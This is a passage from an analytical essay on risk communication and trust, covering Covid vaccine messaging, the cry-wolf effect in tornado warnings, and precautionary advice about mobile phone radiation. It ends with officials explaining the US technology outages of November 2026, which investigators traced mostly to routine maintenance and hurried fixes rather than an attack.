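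Of those who had become more sceptical, 91 per cent said they found the communication incomprehensible, compared with 26 per cent of those who had become more open-minded. Their most common complaints were that officials' claims did not match what then happened, and that people kept catching the virus after hearing that the vaccine was 90 per cent effective. Among everyone who thought information had been missing, 42 per cent most wanted detailed figures on side effects.

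Wegwarth and colleagues give an American example of what such people may have had in mind. Anthony Fauci, the president's chief medical adviser, gradually raised his public estimate of the share of people who needed vaccination to protect the population from 60–70 per cent to 85 per cent. They report that he later said the early figures had not exactly reflected his view, because he had adjusted them to what he felt the public would accept.

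These complaints deserve to be taken seriously, but they are weak evidence that official communication changed people's views. The survey asked people to judge this for themselves, which few can do reliably. Someone who had turned against vaccines because of a friend's illness, or a video, might well blame politicians when asked. People who were already sceptical may also have found official statements harder to follow, or been less inclined to try. We also don't know how the same 763 people would have reacted to clearer messages.

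Another part of the survey shows that what people say they want can be a poor predictor of how they react. Participants ranked four messages about a vaccine by how trustworthy they seemed. One gave both benefits and harms as numbers of people out of a thousand or so, as guidelines for health communication recommend, and 28 per cent of participants ranked it first. Another said only that the vaccine was 90 per cent effective, and 29 per cent ranked it first. Even among those who most wanted figures on side effects, about a third ranked this second message first, although it did not mention harms. The researchers suggest that it felt familiar because officials had repeated it for two years. They also think that some people trusted none of the messages but had to pick one.

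Records of what people did are more informative. Joi (2026), in *Major study suggests transparent communication is key to vaccine uptake*, describes a *Lancet* study that tracked the attitudes of 1.1 million people and whether they eventually got vaccinated. Most of the hesitancy reflected specific concerns about novelty, safety and effectiveness, and many hesitant people got vaccinated as evidence became available. This fits Petersen's view that hesitation based on reasons can be answered, but it doesn't establish that transparent communication was key. People might have got vaccinated even if officials had explained things badly, because the evidence was improving and they could see that millions of others had taken the vaccines safely.

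### Whether fear or trust drives compliance

If trust has so little effect on precautions, people may take them mostly out of fear. Officials influence fear too, though apparently less by which policy they choose than by whether it succeeds. In June 2020 a team of political scientists asked 5,461 American adults to imagine an outbreak like Covid-19. Each person read four scenarios, which varied at random in how fast the disease was spreading, how long the state government waited (10, 30 or 60 days), and whether it then did nothing, ordered social distancing or told people to stay at home. At the end of each scenario, people learned whether new cases had risen, stayed level or fallen two weeks later. They then reported whether they felt frightened, feared that things would get worse, or wanted to stock up on essentials.

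Whether the response succeeded affected fear far more than anything else did. Falling cases reduced the share of frightened answers by 30 to 35 percentage points. A fast-spreading disease raised the separate measures of fear by only 2 to 8 points compared with a slow one. Acting sooner reduced fear a little, and imposing a full lockdown rather than doing nothing had little or no effect. Approval of the state government followed a similar pattern, rising by 26 points when the response succeeded. Democrats and Republicans reacted almost identically, although they disagreed about much else in the pandemic.

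It is not very surprising that people fear a growing epidemic more than a shrinking one. The scenarios also varied the government's actions rather than its statements, and participants knew the outcome when they answered, whereas real officials have to speak before anyone knows it. Still, the experiment suggests that a show of decisiveness is unlikely to calm people unless the measures work. But if fear is what keeps people wearing masks, a falling infection rate will weaken that motive while the virus is still circulating.

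Hirschfeld and Thielsch found some support for fear as the motive for taking precautions. After allowing for age, sex, education and how much control people felt they had over their lives, concern about Covid-19 accounted for another 15 to 20 per cent of the variation in people's answers about precautions. Trust in the mayor then added only about 4 per cent. They contrast this with a study by Dohle and colleagues from the first wave, in which the perceived risk of infection added 3 to 5 per cent and trust in politics another 11 to 16. They suggest the results differed because by the second wave people knew more about the virus and had less need to rely on trust.

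A simpler possible explanation is that Dohle and colleagues asked about trust in real politics, while Hirschfeld and Thielsch asked about trust in a fictional mayor. Such trust is unlikely to predict how often participants washed their hands as well as their concern about a real virus does. The 4 per cent therefore probably understates what trust in actual officials contributes.

Neither study shows that fear or trust causes compliance. People who take many precautions may become more concerned as a result, or may report concern to justify the trouble they are taking. Trust may both make people more willing to follow advice and make them feel safe enough not to bother. Hirschfeld and Thielsch mention studies in which people with very high trust in the government took fewer precautions.

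Suppose one extra unit of trust directly raises compliance by 0.3 units but also lowers concern by 0.4, and each unit of concern raises compliance by 0.5. The lower concern reduces compliance by 0.2, so the total gain from trust is only 0.1. A researcher who compares people with equal levels of concern will find the direct effect of 0.3 and overestimate what a trust-building campaign would achieve. If trust instead makes people believe official warnings and become more concerned, the same comparison will underestimate the campaign's effect. Officials could gain trust by soothing people or by warning them, with opposite effects on what people do.

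For vaccines, both fear and trust seem to matter. In *Public acceptance of COVID-19 vaccines*, a survey of 18,231 people in eight countries, acceptance ranged from 83 per cent in Denmark to 47 per cent in France and Hungary. People who would not accept a vaccine tended to distrust the authorities and scientists and to be unconcerned about Covid-19. *Exploring the Relationship Between Conspiracy Theory Beliefs and Adherence to Government Guidelines*, from November 2025, emphasises mistrust of institutions and traditional media, but more as a strongly held belief than a demonstrated result. In *Exploring booster vaccine hesitancy*, a 2026 paper on Hong Kong, trust in the authorities was associated with weaker resistance to recommended measures but did not strongly predict whether people adopted them. Fewer than half of the people approached for that survey took part, and trusting people may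 have been more likely to agree.

The Hong Kong result suggests one way to reconcile the findings. Someone who trusts the government may no longer object to a booster but still need a reason to spend an afternoon getting one. Fear of the disease, an employer's rule or a clinic next door could each be that reason. Trust would then matter most when people have an objection to overcome, as with a new vaccine, and least for familiar, easy precautions like those people in the German mayor's town were expected to take. This is a guess, but it fits the experiments better than the idea that either trust or fear dominates everywhere.

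Pressure meant to increase compliance can also lower trust. On 8 November 2021 the Danish government held a press conference announcing the return of vaccination passports, which restricted what unvaccinated people could do. Jørgensen, Bor and Petersen (2024), in *Increased pressure lowered trust among unvaccinated during the COVID-19 pandemic*, found that trust in the pandemic response fell among the unvaccinated. Such a policy aims to get more people vaccinated whether or not they trust the government, but those who still refuse may then be less willing to follow other advice. The study is more realistic than experiments with an invented mayor because it examined an announcement by real officials, although people were reacting to the restriction as well as to anything said about it.

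In a real case of denial like the mayor's, Tanzania's president denied the seriousness of the pandemic. His successor reversed the policy and promoted vaccination. *Understanding the COVID-19 vaccine uptake, acceptance, and hesitancy in Ethiopia and Tanzania*, a review of research in the two countries, credits the change of leadership, free vaccines and more places to get them with raising uptake. But some of the officials who had argued against the vaccine now led the campaign for it, and the review links this to mistrust and low acceptance. Tanzania also had too few health workers and many places that were hard to reach, so nobody knows how many people refused because of the earlier denial and how many had no clinic nearby.

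## What false alarms do to trust in tornado warnings

Sandman's advice to err on the alarming side assumes that false alarms do little harm to an official's credibility. But many forecasters fear a cry-wolf effect, in which people who have heard false alarms take less notice of the next warning.

American tornado warnings provide some of the best evidence on how false alarms affect trust. The National Weather Service issued 3,014 of them in 2025, according to its director, Ken Graham, in *From Vision to Value* (2026). Staff can usually check within days whether a tornado came, whereas it took years to learn whether people could catch BSE. Researchers can also study injuries and deaths as well as survey answers.

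### How forecasters issue and check a warning

A tornado watch means conditions favour tornadoes over a large area, and typically lasts six to eight hours. A tornado warning is more urgent. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Tornadoes* (2025), a local forecast office issues one when somebody has seen a tornado or radar indicates one. People receive warnings through sirens, television, radio and their phones.

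Weather service staff later compare each warning with spotters' reports and surveys of storm damage, according to *Severe weather warnings tornadoes* (2024) from NOAA, the service's parent agency. A warning counts as a false alarm if they find no evidence of a tornado in the warned area during the warning period. In a few of these cases, there may have been a brief tornado that nobody saw.

Wolff, Goodnight and colleagues (2025) give the latest false alarm rate as 69 per cent in *Reflecting on a Decade of Formalized Tornado Emergencies*. At that rate, about 2,080 of the 2025 warnings were false alarms. The official target is 71 per cent or less, so the weather service expects most of its warnings to be false. It accepts this deliberately because radar can show rotation inside a storm before anyone knows whether a tornado will reach the ground, and a forecaster who waited to be sure would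 leave people little time to reach a basement.

### False alarm rates and casualties

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in parts of the United States with different false alarm rates. After allowing for other differences, such as the strength of the tornado, they found that where the false alarm rate was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed 12 to 29 per cent more people and injured 14 to 32 per cent more, depending on how they measured the local rate.

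This is the strongest evidence for the cry-wolf effect because it concerns what happened to people in real tornadoes. But false alarm rates do not vary at random. Forecasters may raise more false alarms where tornadoes are hard to detect, for example because hills or trees block the view. Residents there would also have trouble seeing a tornado coming, which could raise casualties whether or not they trusted the warnings. Casualty figures also cannot show whether people distrusted the warnings, since some may have believed the forecasters but been tired of going down to the basement.

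Simmons and Sutter also estimated how many casualties earlier warnings prevent. This benefit was about as large as the harm from false alarms, so they concluded that the weather service could not reduce casualties by accepting more false alarms to catch more tornadoes, or by doing the reverse. If they are right, forecasters should not simply err on the side of warning, but issuing fewer warnings to avoid false alarms would not save lives either.

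### Perceived errors and trust

Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *False Alarms and Missed Events*, measured trust directly in a large regional survey. People who thought their local warnings were often wrong, through false alarms or missed tornadoes, tended to trust the weather service less. People who trusted it less were less likely to say they would protect themselves in response to a hypothetical warning. The researchers then compared the answers with official records and found that people's impressions of accuracy partly reflected actual errors in their area.

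The cry-wolf theory predicts this sequence, in which errors lead to perceived errors, then to distrust and inaction. However, respondents answered all the survey questions at one time, so the order is uncertain. Someone who already distrusts the government may remember its false alarms better, or count a warning as false when the tornado hit the next town. The survey also measured only how people said they intended to respond.

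*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found little sign that false alarms lead people to distrust tornado warnings and then ignore them. In four surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States, residents overestimated how accurate warnings were. The false alarm rate they perceived did not correlate with the actual rate in their county. Neither the actual rate nor the number of warnings predicted whether people took protective action. People who perceived a higher false alarm rate were more likely to take shelter, as were people who thought warnings were more accurate.

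People who follow the weather closely may both notice more false alarms and take more precautions. This explanation is more likely than that believing warnings are usually false makes people shelter. If so, the result suggests that people can notice false alarms without becoming complacent, though it does not show that false alarms are harmless.

Another survey of the public also found that a county's actual false alarm rate did not predict the rate residents perceived, but the actual rate did predict how they responded to warnings. Residents disagreed widely about what counts as a false alarm.

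### How the findings could fit together

People may misjudge their local false alarm rate because they rarely have enough experience to estimate it. Suppose a warning covers 300 square miles and a tornado, if one comes, damages one of them. The chance that a given warning is followed by damage to a particular house is 1 in 750 if the false alarm rate is 60 per cent, and 1 in 1,500 if it is 80 per cent. A household that receives three warnings a year would therefore expect damage about once in 250 years at the lower rate and once in 500 years at the higher one. At either rate, most households would go a lifetime without damage. They might learn about nearby tornadoes from the news, but news reports are a poor way to distinguish a 60 per cent false alarm rate from an 80 per cent one.

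This makes the surveys easier to believe but the casualties harder to explain. A change in behaviour too small to stand out in a survey might still noticeably change the number of deaths. Suppose 80 per cent of people take shelter and almost all the deaths occur among the other 20 per cent. If more false alarms cut sheltering to 76 per cent, the unprotected group grows to 24 per cent and deaths rise by about a fifth, which is within Simmons and Sutter's range. A survey could miss a four-point drop, especially if people exaggerate how often they shelter.

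The studies also cover different periods. Until October 2007 forecasters warned whole counties, including many people who were a safe distance from the storm. *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* estimates that Americans spent 234 million person-hours a year under warnings between 1996 and 2004, worth $2.7 billion. At $10 million per life, that equals 270 deaths, more than tornadoes cause in most years. The true cost was smaller, because people who ignored a warning lost no time. Forecasters now draw warnings around the storm's likely path, and many residents can check radar on their phones. Lim and colleagues may have found no effect partly because false alarms had become less of a nuisance.

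The cry-wolf effect is probably real but modest. If it were very strong, few people would still take shelter after decades in which most warnings were false.

### Fewer false alarms and more missed tornadoes

The weather service seems to have acted anyway on the fear that false alarms lead people to ignore warnings. In May 2011 a tornado killed about 160 people in Joplin, Missouri, where many residents had waited for further signs of danger before sheltering. Bewley, Brinson and colleagues (2025) evaluated the service for the Commerce Department's inspector general in *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's National Weather Service*. They found that after Joplin, false alarms fell slightly, but more tornadoes arrived without a warning and people had less time to prepare. They could not establish the cause, but the pattern is consistent with forecasters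 demanding stronger evidence before warning. The service met its false alarm target in 9 of the following 12 years, but never met its target, now 72 per cent, for the share of tornadoes preceded by a warning.

Whether this was a good trade depends on how the public responds to each error. Bewley and colleagues found that the weather service had no data on those responses, even though forecasters had apparently changed their practice to avoid one of them. The service also had no official measure of deaths prevented.

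Recent criticism has been about missed events. On 6 March 2026 a thunderstorm in south-west Michigan produced four tornadoes, one of which killed three people in Union City. The weather service had not issued a tornado watch, according to WDET's *National Weather Service says Detroit area office has what it needs* (2026). Michigan's senators, Peters and Slotkin, wrote to Graham to ask why not, and how many staff worked at each office covering the state. In October Gerard complained in *Southwest severe weather outbreak raises concerns about NWS warnings* (2026) that forecasters had failed to warn of a tornado in New Mexico that was clear on radar. Gerard, who used to work for the agency, blames years of neglected training as well as the recent staff cuts.

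Senators may write letters about missed tornadoes because these have identifiable victims, while a false alarm makes thousands of people lose half an hour each. But these complaints come from politicians and meteorologists, so they don't show how much trust residents lost.

### Putting the probability in the warning

Forecasters might be able to weaken the cry-wolf effect without cutting false alarms. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) asked people to decide whether to salt a town's roads on a series of winter nights. Each night, participants saw the forecast low and advice on whether to salt. Salting cost money, but not salting brought a large penalty if the temperature fell below freezing. LeClerc and Joslyn varied the advice's false alarm rate between groups and also told some participants the probability of freezing.

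The experiment had 354 participants and found a significant but moderate cry-wolf effect, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*. Very high false alarm rates led to worse decisions, but so did very low ones, presumably because the advice then didn't recommend salt on some nights when it was worth the cost. Slightly lowering the false alarm rate did not significantly change how often people followed the advice or how well they decided. Adding the probability improved both and made people more likely to trust the advice.

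An adviser might ordinarily tell the road manager, "Tonight's low will be 33°F. Salt the roads." An adviser who wanted fewer false alarms would send the same message on fewer nights. One who gave the probability would say, "Tonight's low will probably be 33°F, with a 40 per cent chance of freezing. Salt the roads." If the roads stay clear after this message, the manager has no reason to think the adviser was wrong. Batteux and colleagues found something similar with vaccines, where people were more forgiving of a representative who had given a range.

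An ordinary tornado warning might read, "Tornado warning for this area. Take shelter now." A forecaster could instead say, "There is about a 3 in 10 chance of a tornado in this area in the next half hour. If we wait until we are sure, you may not have time to reach safety. Take shelter now."

Other researchers found in a similar laboratory game that plain advice was better at persuading people to carry on as normal, while probabilities were better at persuading them to act. Messages with both had most of the advantages of each. Explaining how the adviser had used the probabilities, without giving the numbers, helped little. Officials who want to explain a warning may therefore need to give the probability as well as their reasoning.

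Neither experiment reproduces the conditions of a tornado warning. A road manager has time to think and knows what each mistake costs, whereas a family woken by a siren may have ten minutes. It also matters which probability forecasters give. The chance of a tornado somewhere in the warned area is three in ten, but the chance of damage to a particular house, in the earlier example, would be about 1 in 1,000. Some people would stay in bed if they heard the lower figure, even though a few minutes in the basement might still be worth it.

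The weather service already words its warnings to convey some differences in certainty and severity. Its highest level of warning, the tornado emergency, requires confirmation of a tornado capable of catastrophic damage. Wolff and colleagues examined all 89 emergencies issued under the formal system from 2014 to 2023 and found only three false alarms, all for the same storm in Arkansas. But the false alarm rate rises from 3 to 69 per cent if it includes every emergency without a tornado in the top two damage categories. Wolff and colleagues suggest that the label may unintentionally make ordinary warnings seem less serious. That would be dangerous if people learned to wait for an emergency before taking shelter, because emergencies covered only 18 per cent of the tornadoes that killed anyone.

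### Dangers without a track record

Residents of Carnation, a small town in Washington state, live downstream of a dam and have an alarm to warn them if the dam fails. The alarm has gone off repeatedly when nothing was wrong. Each time, the mayor drove up to the evacuation site and waited. "Nobody's coming up", he told Nautilus in *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*. One resident said she would now wait to learn whether an alarm was real, although she thought that was probably the wrong decision.

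This looks like a much stronger cry-wolf effect than any found for tornadoes, though the evidence is only a few people's accounts. Every alarm in Carnation had been false, while roughly three in ten tornado warnings come true. The sky also usually looks threatening during a tornado warning, so people can see why forecasters were worried even if no tornado appears. An alarm that sounds by mistake on a calm day gives them no such reason to excuse it. An agency that warns of a rare danger could give people a similar reason by saying beforehand how likely the danger is and what evidence prompted the warning.

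An agency warning about advanced AI would have no comparable track record. Thousands of past tornado warnings support the figure of 3 in 10, and anyone can check it against next year's. Suppose an official warns of ten separate rare dangers, each with a 5 per cent chance of happening. Even if those probabilities are exactly right, there is a 60 per cent chance that none happens, and the public could not then tell this official from one who exaggerated every time. A single false alarm may also matter more, since it could be the only thing people know about the agency. Decades after officials gave precautionary advice about mobile phones, people still could not agree on whether the warning had been false.

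## Precautionary advice about mobile phone radiation

In 2000, British officials recommended precautions against a danger from mobile phones that they thought probably did not exist. Unlike tornado forecasters, they could not expect to learn for decades whether they were right, because cancers can take that long to develop. Psychologists have since tested whether such advice calms or alarms people, and how it affects their trust.

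### The Stewart report

By April 2000 Britain had nearly one mobile phone for every two people. Phones and the masts that serve them emit radio waves, which many people feared might cause cancer or harm the brain. When 44 per cent of people used a mobile phone, Ipsos' *Nearly Half of Frequent Users of Mobile Phone Fear Health Risks* reported that 62 per cent of users were interested in a product that might reduce the risk.

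Timotijevic and Barnett (2006), in *Managing the Possible Health Risks of Mobile Telecommunications*, trace the government's policy to an April 1999 statement by Tessa Jowell, the public health minister. She said there was no consistent evidence of a risk but that the public was still concerned, and that "it would be wrong to ignore that concern." She asked for an independent review, which the biologist William Stewart chaired.

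The Independent Expert Group on Mobile Phones published *Mobile Phones and Health*, usually called the Stewart report, in 2000. The group concluded that, on the balance of evidence, radio waves below the existing exposure limits did not harm the general population's health. But some experiments had found subtle biological effects below those limits, and phones had not been in wide use long enough for any illness to show. With the BSE affair still recent, the group would not call phones "totally without potential adverse health effects", and it recommended precautions until more was known.

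The Stewart report advised the government to adopt international limits that were about five times stricter for the public, though it noted that nobody had given detailed scientific evidence for the extra margin. It also recommended sending a leaflet to every household. It said children should avoid non-essential calls because any unrecognised harm might affect them more, since their nervous systems are still developing, their heads absorb more energy and they will be exposed for longer. The Independent reported that Stewart said there was no evidence of a risk to children, but that he would advise parents against giving children "unfettered access" to phones.

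The group's advice on masts had less to do with radiation. People near a mast were typically exposed to radiation hundreds or thousands of times below the limits, and the group saw no general risk to their health. It still recommended keeping a mast's strongest beam off school grounds unless the school and parents agreed. It argued that putting up masts insensitively could harm people's well-being, regardless of any effect from the radio waves.

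A later edition of the Department of Health's leaflet said that research had found no link between brain cancer and less than ten years of phone use, but that the effects of longer use were less clear. A 2024 review of human studies for the World Health Organization concluded that mobile phones probably do not cause brain cancer. But a companion 2025 review of animal experiments found more tumours of two kinds in exposed male rats, and scientists disagree about what that means for people. Eggeling‐Böcker, Karabetsos and colleagues (2026), in *RF‐EMF Risk Perception and Trust in Radiation Protection Authorities*, sum up the position as "no established health risks".

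### Two experiments in Innsbruck

The British government said in its response to the Stewart report that it expected the precautions to reduce public concern. *The Precautionary Principle and Risk Perception* (Wiedemann and Schütz, 2005) tested that expectation on students and employees of the University of Innsbruck in Austria.

In October 2003, 246 people read a short text about "electrosmog", a popular name for the electromagnetic fields around phones and masts. It said the risks were debated and that the international commission on radiation protection considered current limits adequate. Some people read only this, while others also read one of three statements about precautions: that the commission nevertheless recommended keeping exposure as low as possible, that many communities wanted no masts near schools and hospitals, or that Switzerland had made its limits ten times stricter where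 people spend long periods.

People who read about any of the precautions felt more threatened by electrosmog than those who read only the basic text. The published statistics imply a Cohen's *f* of about 0.22, or a gap of roughly half a standard deviation. Before reading, the groups had given similar ratings to six other risks, including smoking and nuclear power, so the difference probably came from the texts.

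This experiment did not measure trust, but one with 84 people the following March did. Some participants read that many local authorities wanted residents to have a say in where masts went. They had less trust that the public's health was protected, again by about half a standard deviation, but it was not clear that they felt more threatened. With so few participants, the true fall in trust could be anywhere from less than a tenth of a standard deviation to nearly one.

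The wording also makes the results hard to apply to a government that announces its own precautions. An Austrian who reads that Switzerland has tightened its limits tenfold learns that people in a neighbouring country are better protected. Someone who reads that local authorities want residents involved may infer that residents are not currently consulted. Readers could reasonably feel more threatened, or less trusting, because the authorities seemed to disagree.

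In both experiments, half the participants also read that some scientists saw substantial uncertainty about whether current protection was sufficient. This made no clear difference to any answer. Wiedemann and Schütz found that surprising because uncertainty is the reason for taking precautions. They suggested that the sentence may have been too weak. Every version of the text already mentioned a widespread debate, so readers probably knew that scientists disagreed.

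### Larger tests

A 2006 study by Wiedemann and other colleagues again found that precautions raised perceived risk and lowered trust. Several other teams also found that perceived risk rose, but mostly among students or other people who were easy to recruit. In *Improving Precautionary Communication in the EMF Field?*, Boehmert, Wiedemann and Croft (2016) tried to reproduce the rise among 1,717 Australians chosen to resemble the general population, and to find a way of explaining precautions that would prevent it.

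A later experiment did not reproduce the effect found in Innsbruck. People who read a basic text about safety limits rated the danger of mobile phone calls at 4.21 out of 7 on average. Those who also read advice on reducing exposure, such as using a headset, rated it at 4.35, a difference that could easily be chance. With about 280 people in each group, an effect as large as the one in Innsbruck would almost certainly have shown up.

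Another group also read that the advice was meant to give concerned people a way to reduce their exposure, and not based on scientific evidence of a benefit. Their rating of 4.20 was not clearly different. A further group read that the precautions work because exposure falls steeply with distance and a person's own phone normally exposes them more than masts do. This explanation raised the perceived danger of phoning without precautions from 4.55 to 5.05, although the researchers had expected it to reassure people. The perceived danger with precautions stayed at about 3. The reaction seems sensible, because anyone who learns that a headset greatly reduces exposure also learns that exposure is much higher without one.

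A 2020 review by Boehmert, Freudenstein and Wiedemann found that precautionary advice slightly raised the perceived risk of phones and masts but had no clear effect on the perceived risk of radio waves in general, according to *Does personal relevance moderate communication effects?*, a paper on 5G networks. Fewer studies had measured the advice's effects on trust, and their results were inconsistent.

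Eggeling‐Böcker and colleagues have since run the best test of how such advice affects trust, with 2,169 people in Germany and Greece in spring 2024. All participants read that there was no evidence of harm below the legal limits, though some uncertainty remained. One group also read simple advice on reducing exposure from their phones. Another read the same advice and an explanation that precaution means acting before anyone has established a risk, whereas prevention deals with known risks. The table gives average ratings from 1 to 7.

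| What people rated | Basic text | Text with advice | Text with advice and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worry about phones and masts | 3.31 | 3.44 | 3.61 |
| Danger of phones without precautions | 3.90 | 4.26 | 4.34 |
| Danger of phones with precautions | 3.05 | 3.14 | 3.27 |
| Trust in radiation authorities | 4.44 | 4.42 | 4.37 |
| Confidence in reducing their own exposure | 4.54 | 5.08 | 5.09 |
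| Consistency of the text | 5.05 | 5.34 | 5.36 |

The simple advice did not clearly change worry or trust. The sample was large enough to rule out a fall in trust of more than about a sixth of a point, which is much smaller than the fall in Innsbruck. Trust differed far more between the two countries, averaging about 4.7 among Germans and 4.1 among Greeks. The advice did raise the perceived danger of using a phone without precautions by about a quarter of a standard deviation, and made people more confident that they could reduce their exposure.

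Explaining the idea of precaution did not help. People who read the explanation were clearly more worried than those who read only the basic text, but not clearly more worried than those who read the simple advice. The explanation may have alarmed some of them, or they may have taken the longer text as a sign of a more serious problem. The researchers had hoped the explanation would make the message seem less contradictory, but readers already found the text with advice more consistent than the text without it.

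Eggeling‐Böcker and colleagues suggest that advice about people's own phones gives them some control, while news of stricter official limits leaves them dependent on other people's decisions. This could explain why the early experiments found more alarm, but nobody has compared the two kinds of message directly. In *Because People Are Concerned*, an essay that the phone company Vodafone commissioned, Sandman had predicted that governments' own precautions would more often alarm people who were already concerned, and that offering a range of voluntary precautions would reassure them. The later results support him only partly, because the advice made people feel more in control but no less worried.

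### How people read the British leaflets

In 2000 the Department of Health published leaflets on phones and masts. In the phone leaflet, it admitted "significant gaps in our scientific knowledge" and advised people to keep calls short, discourage under-16s from making non-essential ones and compare how much energy different handsets deposit in the body. *Public responses to precautionary information from the department of health (UK)* (Barnett, Timotijevic and colleagues, 2007) reports a survey of a representative sample of 1,742 people. Only 15 per cent had come across the phone leaflet and 10 per cent the mast leaflet. Those who knew of the advice tended to report more concern, but worried people are also more likely to pick up a leaflet about radiation.

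Others may have heard similar advice from the press. The sociologist Adam Burgess complains in *Cellular Phones, Public Fears, and a Culture of Precaution* that the Guardian advised children to hold phones at a distance, while no British outlet covered a report for the Dutch government that found no need to limit children's use.

In *Precautionary Advice about Mobile Phones*, Barnett, Timotijevic and colleagues showed 173 volunteers the leaflet's three pieces of advice in late 2005. For each piece, between 50 and 60 per cent said it increased their concern. Some volunteers read that the government was taking precautions because of scientific uncertainty, and others that it was doing so because of public concern, but the reason given made no difference to their answers. Most volunteers valued precaution in principle, rating its value at 3.8 out of 5 on average. They were much less sure that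 it showed good government, which they rated at 2.9.

Every group in this study received the advice. Later experiments that included a group without it found smaller effects than these answers suggest.

In Timotijevic and Barnett's focus groups in London and Brighton, hardly anyone knew that the government had adopted a precautionary approach. When the researchers told them, many did not believe it, because companies were still putting up masts and the government had earned billions from selling licences to phone companies. One man called it contradictory to say there was no evidence of risk and then recommend caution. Few people became worried when they heard the advice, but some who had protested against masts took it as confirmation. One said, "It makes me think that we're right, then, with our concerns."

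Burgess argues that precautionary advice creates fear because people take it as a sign of real danger. The focus groups provide some evidence of this among people who were already worried, but little among the rest.

### Feelings, uncertainty and precautions

An official who promises to take a fear seriously could mean acknowledging the feeling ("Any parent would wonder about a mast beside the playground"), acknowledging uncertainty ("Nobody has yet studied people who have used these phones for twenty years"), or taking a precaution ("We will point the main beam away from the school").

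An official can do any of these without the others. Jowell acknowledged the public's concern and commissioned research but announced no precautions. A council might take a precaution while dismissing the concern, for example by quietly moving a mast while telling parents they are being silly.

The experiments mainly tested statements about uncertainty and precautions, and none tested a message telling readers that their fear was reasonable. The Australian text offering advice to concerned people came closest, but it explained the authorities' motives without saying whether the concern was justified. These studies therefore give officials no reason to avoid validating people's fears, but they also do not support Sandman and Lanard's claim that validation helps people bear those fears.

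Sandman thinks officials should answer public concern directly, for example by admitting mistakes and sharing control, and should base precautions on the evidence of danger. Otherwise they may spend money on small dangers that upset people and neglect larger ones that don't. This is good advice about radiation limits, but the Stewart group's point about well-being complicates it for masts. If a mast outside a bedroom window makes someone miserable, moving it may be worthwhile even if its radio waves are harmless.

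### Whether more concern is a failure

Wiedemann and Schütz count extra fear as a harm of precaution, since anxiety is itself bad for people. A rise in concern is a failure if the aim was to calm the public, as the British government hoped. But some rise may be appropriate when the danger is uncertain, because someone who had assumed phones were completely safe, and then learned that an expert group could not rule out harm, had a reason to worry slightly more. Boehmert and colleagues accept that officials may even want more concern if it leads people to protect themselves.

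Lanard's standard is that the public should be as frightened as the experts are. The experiments cannot show whether people ended up too worried by that standard. Every answer except 1 on their seven-point scales indicates some danger, but no point on the scales marks how much danger the evidence supports.

The evidence that concern leads to precautions is also weak. Among the 173 British volunteers, concern about phones strongly predicted an intention to change behaviour. But two of the three questions about intentions asked what people would do "because I am concerned", so a strong link was almost guaranteed. People who said the leaflet's advice had increased their concern were not clearly more likely to intend any change.

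Extra concern about radiation was easier to defend in 2000, when few people had used a mobile phone for ten years, than it is now. Even then, it could distract people from a better-established danger. The Stewart group found good evidence that using a phone while driving substantially increases the risk of an accident, and that hands-free phones are about as distracting as hand-held ones. A driver who bought a hands-free kit to avoid radiation, and then started making calls on the motorway because of it, would have been more likely to crash.

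## The American technology outages of November 2026 and the suspicion of AI

In November 2026 American officials had a few hours to say whether someone, or some AI system, was attacking the country's computers, whereas scientists had decades to study whether mobile phones cause cancer. Investigators have found no attack, so the officials who denied one seem to have been right. AI may still have played a part, because companies and agencies were hurrying to repair security flaws that AI tools had found, and hurried repairs can break things. Officials struggled to explain this more complicated possibility to people who feared an attack.

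### The failures of 11 to 17 November

Microsoft's Outlook email and Teams meeting services failed in the same working week that flights were halted. The Associated Press reported a failure of several hours (*Takeaways from Mullin's testimony on cyber outages, the Texas-LSU flight and immigration*, KSL), while Tangermann (2026) reported days without access (*Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*). Microsoft said AI had not caused the fault.

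On Friday 13 November, at about 3.30 p.m. Eastern time, communications became unstable at 17 of the 22 centres from which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) directs aircraft between airports. Sean Duffy, the transportation secretary, announced a national halt to departures, and traffic did not resume until 8.15 p.m., according to *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026).

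Within five days the FAA published a fairly detailed account, which IANS's *US Senator says recent outages show no sign of cyberattack so far* (2026) summarises. Excess data had flooded the agency's telecommunications network and disrupted its radio and radar feeds. The FAA suspected a radar station in Amarillo, Texas, and a radio station in El Dorado, Arkansas, where a contractor, L3Harris, had been installing a new router. The network stabilised after engineers isolated both sites.

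On 30 November L3Harris announced that two types of router were incompatible, and that moving one circuit from copper to fibre had made the problem worse. The next day the FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, told Congress that the cause was a new router on a flawed fibre line (AP, *FAA leader explains how faulty technology in Arkansas disrupted air traffic*, 2026). Neither explanation involves AI. The two accounts fit together reasonably well but spread the blame differently. L3Harris has asked the router's manufacturer for a software change, whereas a flawed line could be the fault of whoever installed or maintained it.

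Some cash machines also stopped working as problems spread through the banking industry, affecting JPMorgan Chase among others. By Tuesday 17 November, people were having trouble with Apple's App Store, Apple Pay and iCloud photographs. *More Outages Today, Still No Evidence of Cyberattacks* (Sexton, 2026) also reported problems at the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's largest spy agency. The NSA said service on some internal systems had deteriorated during scheduled routine maintenance, but its most important capabilities kept working. *As criticism mounts, Trump administration says tech outages not coordinated* (Chiacu, Alper and Stone, 2026) reported a technology failure on every weekday from Thursday to Tuesday.

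*Old infrastructure, AI-driven fixes behind wave of US outages* (Kitson, 2026) reports that investigators traced "almost all" of the failures to routine maintenance or software bugs. A bank customer could learn from this broad explanation that nobody stole her money, but not why the bank's maintenance went wrong that week.

### What officials said

The FAA's first notice ordered the halt "due to extraordinary circumstances and for reasons of safety", according to a picture caption in YouGov's *Technology & digital*. This was a drastic action with hardly any explanation, so travellers could reasonably imagine a cause worse than a router problem.

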